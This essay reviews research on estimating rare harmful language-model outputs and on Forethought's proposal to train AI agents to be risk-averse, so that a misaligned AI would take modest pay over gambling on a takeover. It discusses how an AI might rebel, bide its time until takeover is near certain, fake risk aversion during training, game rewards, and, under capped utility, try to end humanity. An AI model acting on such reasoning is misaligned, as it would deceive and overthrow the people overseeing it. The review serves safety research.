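Suppose a model shows no catastrophic behavior on 100 million training inputs. Statistically, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 million, which would mean 30,000 catastrophes over a trillion uses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) argue that training therefore can't make a behavior rare enough if even one occurrence is unacceptable. A change in the inputs, such as a deliberate attack, can also make a rare behavior common.

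"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several estimation methods on three small language models. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution to find the true probabilities, then chose target tokens that ranked first with a probability between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

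Two of the methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then use importance sampling, the technique that made link failures common in a simulated network. One treats each input token separately, while the other accounts for interactions between tokens.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that triggers the event. The better of its two versions, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activity just before it picks a token and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent. The other, simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

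Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into typical factors by which an estimate was too high or too low, they are:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, combined tokens | 6.1 | 5.3 |

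Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it can fail when the triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability that it produces a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the bad inputs the method finds, which developers already do. Activation extrapolation could offer a new way to train.

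These errors are somewhat understated, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They also note that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets. Their alternative reaches the rare event in stages, much as a probability of 1 in 1 billion is the product of nine chances of 1 in 10. It often beat quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate.

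Both studies predict a single token, while a harmful response usually takes many. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful response to a given request. They make the model less safe by altering its internal activity, sample responses from this version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be wrong for another.

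### Forecasting the worst request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than its developers tested. For each test request, they measure the probability p of the unwanted behavior, even if no response shows it. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high.

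Suppose the worst of 100 requests has p = 1 in 1 billion and the worst of 1,000 has p = 1 in 10 million. If log(−log p) is linear in the log of the number of requests, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by 7/9. The forecast for p is then about 1 in 280,000 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 17,000 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared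 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The average error was only 5 percentage points for a different risk, the highest chance that a system prompt would lead a model to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that seeks power.

These forecasts depend on future requests resembling the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Attackers will try to find requests the developers didn't think of, so the worst request in actual use could be much worse than forecast.

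### Harm that earns a good score

A planner calculates the average, value at risk, CVaR and CPT scores from the distribution of rewards, so two policies with the same distribution get the same scores, however much harm one of them causes. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the right dose 99.9% of the time and a fatal dose otherwise, but its reward model scores both answers 10 because both are clear and polite. The average is 10, and so is the CVaR for any α. If some other answers score less than 10, training on the lowest-scoring fraction will leave out the fatal answer, because its score is among the highest.

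Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment and that a program can learn to exploit their errors. They also had a different language model judge the responses, with broadly similar rankings. This agreement makes it less likely that the gains come from quirks of one reward model, but two automated judges can still miss the same harm.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures the problem directly in small grid worlds. The researchers trained four models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on a visible reward and hid a separate safety score from them. Before training, the models did badly, and there was no gap between the two scores. A gap opened during training, so the researchers attribute it to optimizing the visible reward. They could measure the gap because they had a safety score for every grid world, but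 chatbot developers don't have a score for every harm a chatbot might cause.

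## A proposal to make AI agents risk-averse

Training on the lowest scores makes a language model careful about its reward. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a different kind of caution. They suggest training AI agents so that money, computing power and other resources have strongly diminishing utility for them. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might otherwise gamble on seizing power because it has little to lose. With this training, it would prefer a likely but modest payment for its work to that gamble.

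In most of the earlier cases, the disaster was also bad by the planner's own objective. Here the disaster is bad for humans, but an AI that cares only about making paperclips would count a successful takeover as the best possible outcome. Developers can't solve this by raising the penalty for a takeover, because a misaligned agent is one that didn't adopt their penalties. The proposal instead lowers the value the agent places on a successful takeover.

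### Why $394 can beat a chance of everything

Suppose an AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it is risk-neutral in resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If it also believes there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise, they would have to offer 98%.

Forethought recommends the utility function

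u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α (alpha) sets how risk-averse it is. This is the exponential utility of the airline section, with its constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), applied to wealth instead of travel time. Utility can never exceed 1. With α = 0.01, $460 already has a utility of 0.99, so the rest of the universe can add only 0.01.

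The agent's options are then:

- rebel: a 50% chance of unlimited resources, otherwise $0, for an expected utility of at most 0.5
- cooperate: a 51% chance of a payment x, otherwise $0, for an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

Cooperation is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which means that x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. At Forethought's figure of $394, cooperating scores 0.5001. In general, if the agent believes it will be paid with probability p and could rebel successfully with probability q, the payment must exceed

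(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

The table shows the payment needed when q is 50%.

| α | p = 51% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $393 | $179 | $81 |
| 0.0001 | $39,300 | $17,900 | $8,100 |
| 0.000001 | $3.93 million | $1.79 million | $811,000 |

The agent in the last row is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. It is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Humans could still afford to pay it. If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is worth as much to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million as much as a wage of about $1,000 a day. Forethought considers $1,000 a day cheap for a superintelligent worker.

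Choosing $394 over the universe is consistent with expected utility theory, though it may look foolish, because the agent satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. CARA is also practical because the agent's choices don't depend on its wealth. The agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can grade its choices without knowing how much it owns.

The second advantage is that a CARA agent won't accept a series of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone. Many risk-averse people would reject one favorable gamble but accept a hundred of them, because the results average out. An AI that expects to make a choice many times, or that has many copies making the same choice, might reason the same way and become risk-neutral. A CARA agent accepts a gamble X only if the average of e^(−αX) is below 1. For independent gambles these averages multiply, so if each one is above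 1, the product is too, and the agent rejects the whole series.

### Agents that are too strong or too timid

No payment works if the agent thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. An AI that is 95% sure a rebellion would succeed would have to be more than 95% sure of its wages to choose working for humans instead. Forethought concedes this and hopes that developers can pay earlier, less confident AIs to reveal their misalignment and help make later systems safe. But an AI that expects to grow stronger could collect its wages now and rebel once success is nearly certain.

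Making the agent even more risk-averse creates a different problem. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. Once α is above about 0.07, the agent steals the $10, because it is so easily satisfied that only the probability of getting something matters to it.

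### Whose attitude to risk an agent should follow

An AI agent that books tables or invests savings takes risks on behalf of its user. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk should guide such an agent. They imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An agent that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

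The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three rules for people who take risks for others. Under a deferential rule, the agent adopts the client's attitude to risk. Under a "required" rule, the agent must adopt the attitude set by some outside standard, regardless of the client's. Under a permissive rule, the agent may use any reasonable attitude, including its own. Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference most plausible for an AI that represents its user, for example by sending emails in the user's name. They are less sure that an AI used as a tool for getting results should defer. Someone who always chooses the safe investment will probably retire with far less money, so deferring to their caution about each investment may defeat their aim of a secure retirement.

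This question is separate from Forethought's, which is about the agent's own resources. An AI can be risk-averse about its wages and still take risks with a client's money if its pay is designed to encourage that. Hedge funds design pay this way for traders, who are usually more cautious with their own money than their employers want them to be with the fund's money.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

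Kate's choice conflicts with expected utility theory if her utilities are fixed. A half chance of a dinner worth more than twice as much as the mediocre one has the higher expected utility, so under the theory she should try the new restaurant. A defender of the theory could explain her choice by assigning a lower utility to going hungry after a gamble. In *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak instead keeps the utilities and changes how they combine.

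Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), ranks the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent counts the worst utility in full, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent might use r(p) = p². A coin flip that gains 200 or loses 100 units of utility has an expected utility of 50, but the risk-averse agent values it at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 and declines. Cumulative prospect theory also weights outcomes by rank, but Buchak's theory has no reference point and is meant to describe rational choice.

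It also allows the Allais choices. Suppose the utilities of nothing, the decent prize and the splendid prize are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The certain decent prize scores 1, and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the other pair, the 11% chance of the decent prize scores 0.0121 and the 10% chance of the splendid one scores 0.02. The agent therefore takes the certain prize in the first pair and the chance of the splendid prize in the second.

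Defenders of the independence axiom, which these choices violate, argue that only one outcome will happen, so the outcomes that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Buchak answers that attitudes to risk concern how to pursue one's goals. Someone may reasonably want a guarantee of something decent, and whether an option provides one depends on all its outcomes together.

Another objection is that someone could exploit an agent with these preferences. Suppose the agent holds the first Allais gamble, which gives an 89% chance of the decent prize, a 10% chance of the splendid one and a 1% chance of nothing. It pays a small fee to exchange this for the certain decent prize. A draw then determines whether the 89% event has happened. If it has, the agent gets the decent prize. If not, a dealer offers to swap the decent prize for a 10 in 11 chance of the splendid one. This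 chance now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the decent prize, so the agent pays a second fee and accepts. Overall, the agent has the same odds of each prize as in the original gamble, but it has paid one or two fees.

Defenders of Buchak's theory have two replies. An agent that looks ahead will see that it would accept the second offer, so it won't pay for the first exchange. Or the agent can settle on a plan at the start and refuse the second offer, so it pays one fee and keeps the certain prize it wanted. I think these replies answer the charge that the agent must lose money for nothing, but the first agent would pay somebody to take away its later choice, and the second has to act against its preference when the offer comes. Forethought prefers CARA partly because it avoids this problem. An AI that saw it could be exploited might revise its attitude to risk, and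 the deal with humans would no longer hold.

### When risk aversion favors extinction

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome doesn't always lead to what most people would call caution. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a risk-weighted theory can recommend hastening human extinction. The usual argument for preventing extinction is that the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives, but it could also contain an enormous number of miserable ones. If extinction ranks between these two futures, hastening it reduces the chance of the worse one.

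Suppose the future has a 40% chance of being happy, with a utility of 100, a 30% chance of ending early in extinction, with a utility of 0, and a 30% chance of being miserable, with a utility of −100. Expected utility is +10, so survival is worth the risk. With r(p) = p², the value is

−100 + 0.7² × 100 + 0.4² × 100 = −35,

so certain extinction, at 0, would be better. Even a small step toward extinction helps. If a project raised its probability from 30% to 30.7% by making both other futures proportionally less likely, the risk-weighted value would rise by 0.1, while expected utility would fall by 0.1.

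Buchak has also argued, as Clatterbuck and colleagues report, that anyone who chooses for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. On this view, a planner acting for all of humanity would have to take the result seriously, even if others might dismiss it as the product of unusually strong risk aversion.

The argument depends heavily on how likely a miserable future is. If a miserable future has a 5% probability and a happy one 65%, the risk-weighted value is +32.5 and extinction is much worse than survival. Setting the utility of extinction to 0 also leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, and many people would say that killing them would be wrong whatever the result of the calculation. Others would take the conclusion as a reason to reject risk weighting. But extinction also has the higher expected utility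 if miserable futures are likely enough or bad enough, so the conclusion alone isn't a reason to prefer one theory to the other.

Forethought identifies a similar danger in its own proposal. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose an AI values only human welfare and applies u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) to it. A 1 in 100 million chance of −2,000 units of welfare lowers its expected utility by about 4.9, while unlimited welfare can add at most 1. The AI would prefer a guaranteed welfare of zero to a future almost sure to be wonderful, and it might try to end humanity to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with a goal of maximizing welfare. It considers risk aversion safer in an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions within set limits.

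### How risk-averse current models are

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured language models' attitudes to risk by offering them hypothetical gambles. In one test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The point at which it switched to the sure amount shows how much it valued the gamble. The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 because the sure amounts were whole numbers. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

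Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the average. Older models also came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newer models, being both more risk-averse and less consistent. (The paper's text calls it more stable than the others, but the figures show the opposite. Its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for the other three models.)

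In another test, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly what share of the average each model would give up for a guaranteed payment. The last two rows are calculated from the CARA formula.

| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
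| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | 0% | 43% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level of stakes. The larger models became more cautious as the stakes rose, but much less than the agents Forethought describes. With α = 0.01, an agent would accept only slightly more than the $5 million it was sure to get anyway.

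The models also differed in whether they adjusted to whoever they were choosing for. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 in both cases, so a cautious user would have to tell it to be careful. All these gambles had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how models treat a rare disaster.

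Training language models to be harmless, helpful and honest seems to make them more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found this effect in *AI as Decision-Maker*, a study of 50 models. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. This caution could cost users money, since some of the risks the models avoid are worth taking.

### Training caution at small stakes

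Developers can't let an AI practice on real chances to take over the world. They have to train it on small gambles and hope that the attitude carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with hypothetical choices. (Thornley is a coauthor of this study and the next one.) They trained Qwen3-8B on small prizes, then asked it to choose between a safe "Cooperate" option and riskier ones when the prizes were astronomically large. Before training, it cooperated about 2% of the time. Afterward, the rates were:

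- about 70% when it learned to imitate correct answers, with or without extra questions in which the best options were tied
- 52% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers
- 39% when the researchers altered its internal activity instead

The attitude carried over to a surprising extent, but a model that cooperates 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of cooperating in all of ten independent cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

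In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried training a model with a description of a character instead of correct answers. The description included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and specified CARA with α = 0.01. One copy of the model received the description in its instructions and acted as a teacher. A second copy learned to respond like the teacher without seeing the description. It trained on open-ended situations, so it never saw the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

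The researchers trained four models this way, then changed the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. For the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on correct answers. For the two Gemma models, the versions trained on correct answers did as well or better. On every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, the character-trained version of the larger Gemma model was too cautious, which is the fault that leads an agent to steal $10.

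All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could undermine the deals, because Forethought wants to delay payment for work that humans can't yet evaluate, such as safety research. If an AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a payment delayed by five years has to be $633 to be worth as much to it as $393 now. At 50% a year, the delayed payment would have to be about $3,000.

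Forethought also suggests paying AIs real money throughout their ordinary training, with payments sized so that each unit of reward adds the same amount of utility. If α is 0.01 and each unit adds 0.1, the first unit earns the AI about $10.50 and the ninth about $69. An AI that learns to maximize its average reward then also maximizes its average utility of money, even if nobody knows the probabilities. The AI learns nothing about risk from tasks that can only succeed or fail, because it does best by making success as likely as possible, whatever its attitude to risk.

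An AI that already wants power and understands its situation could pretend to be risk-averse until training ends. Forethought hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can pretend in this way. Developers could partly check whether an AI has learned risk aversion by training it on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes of up to $100,000, but an AI that was pretending would pass that test too.
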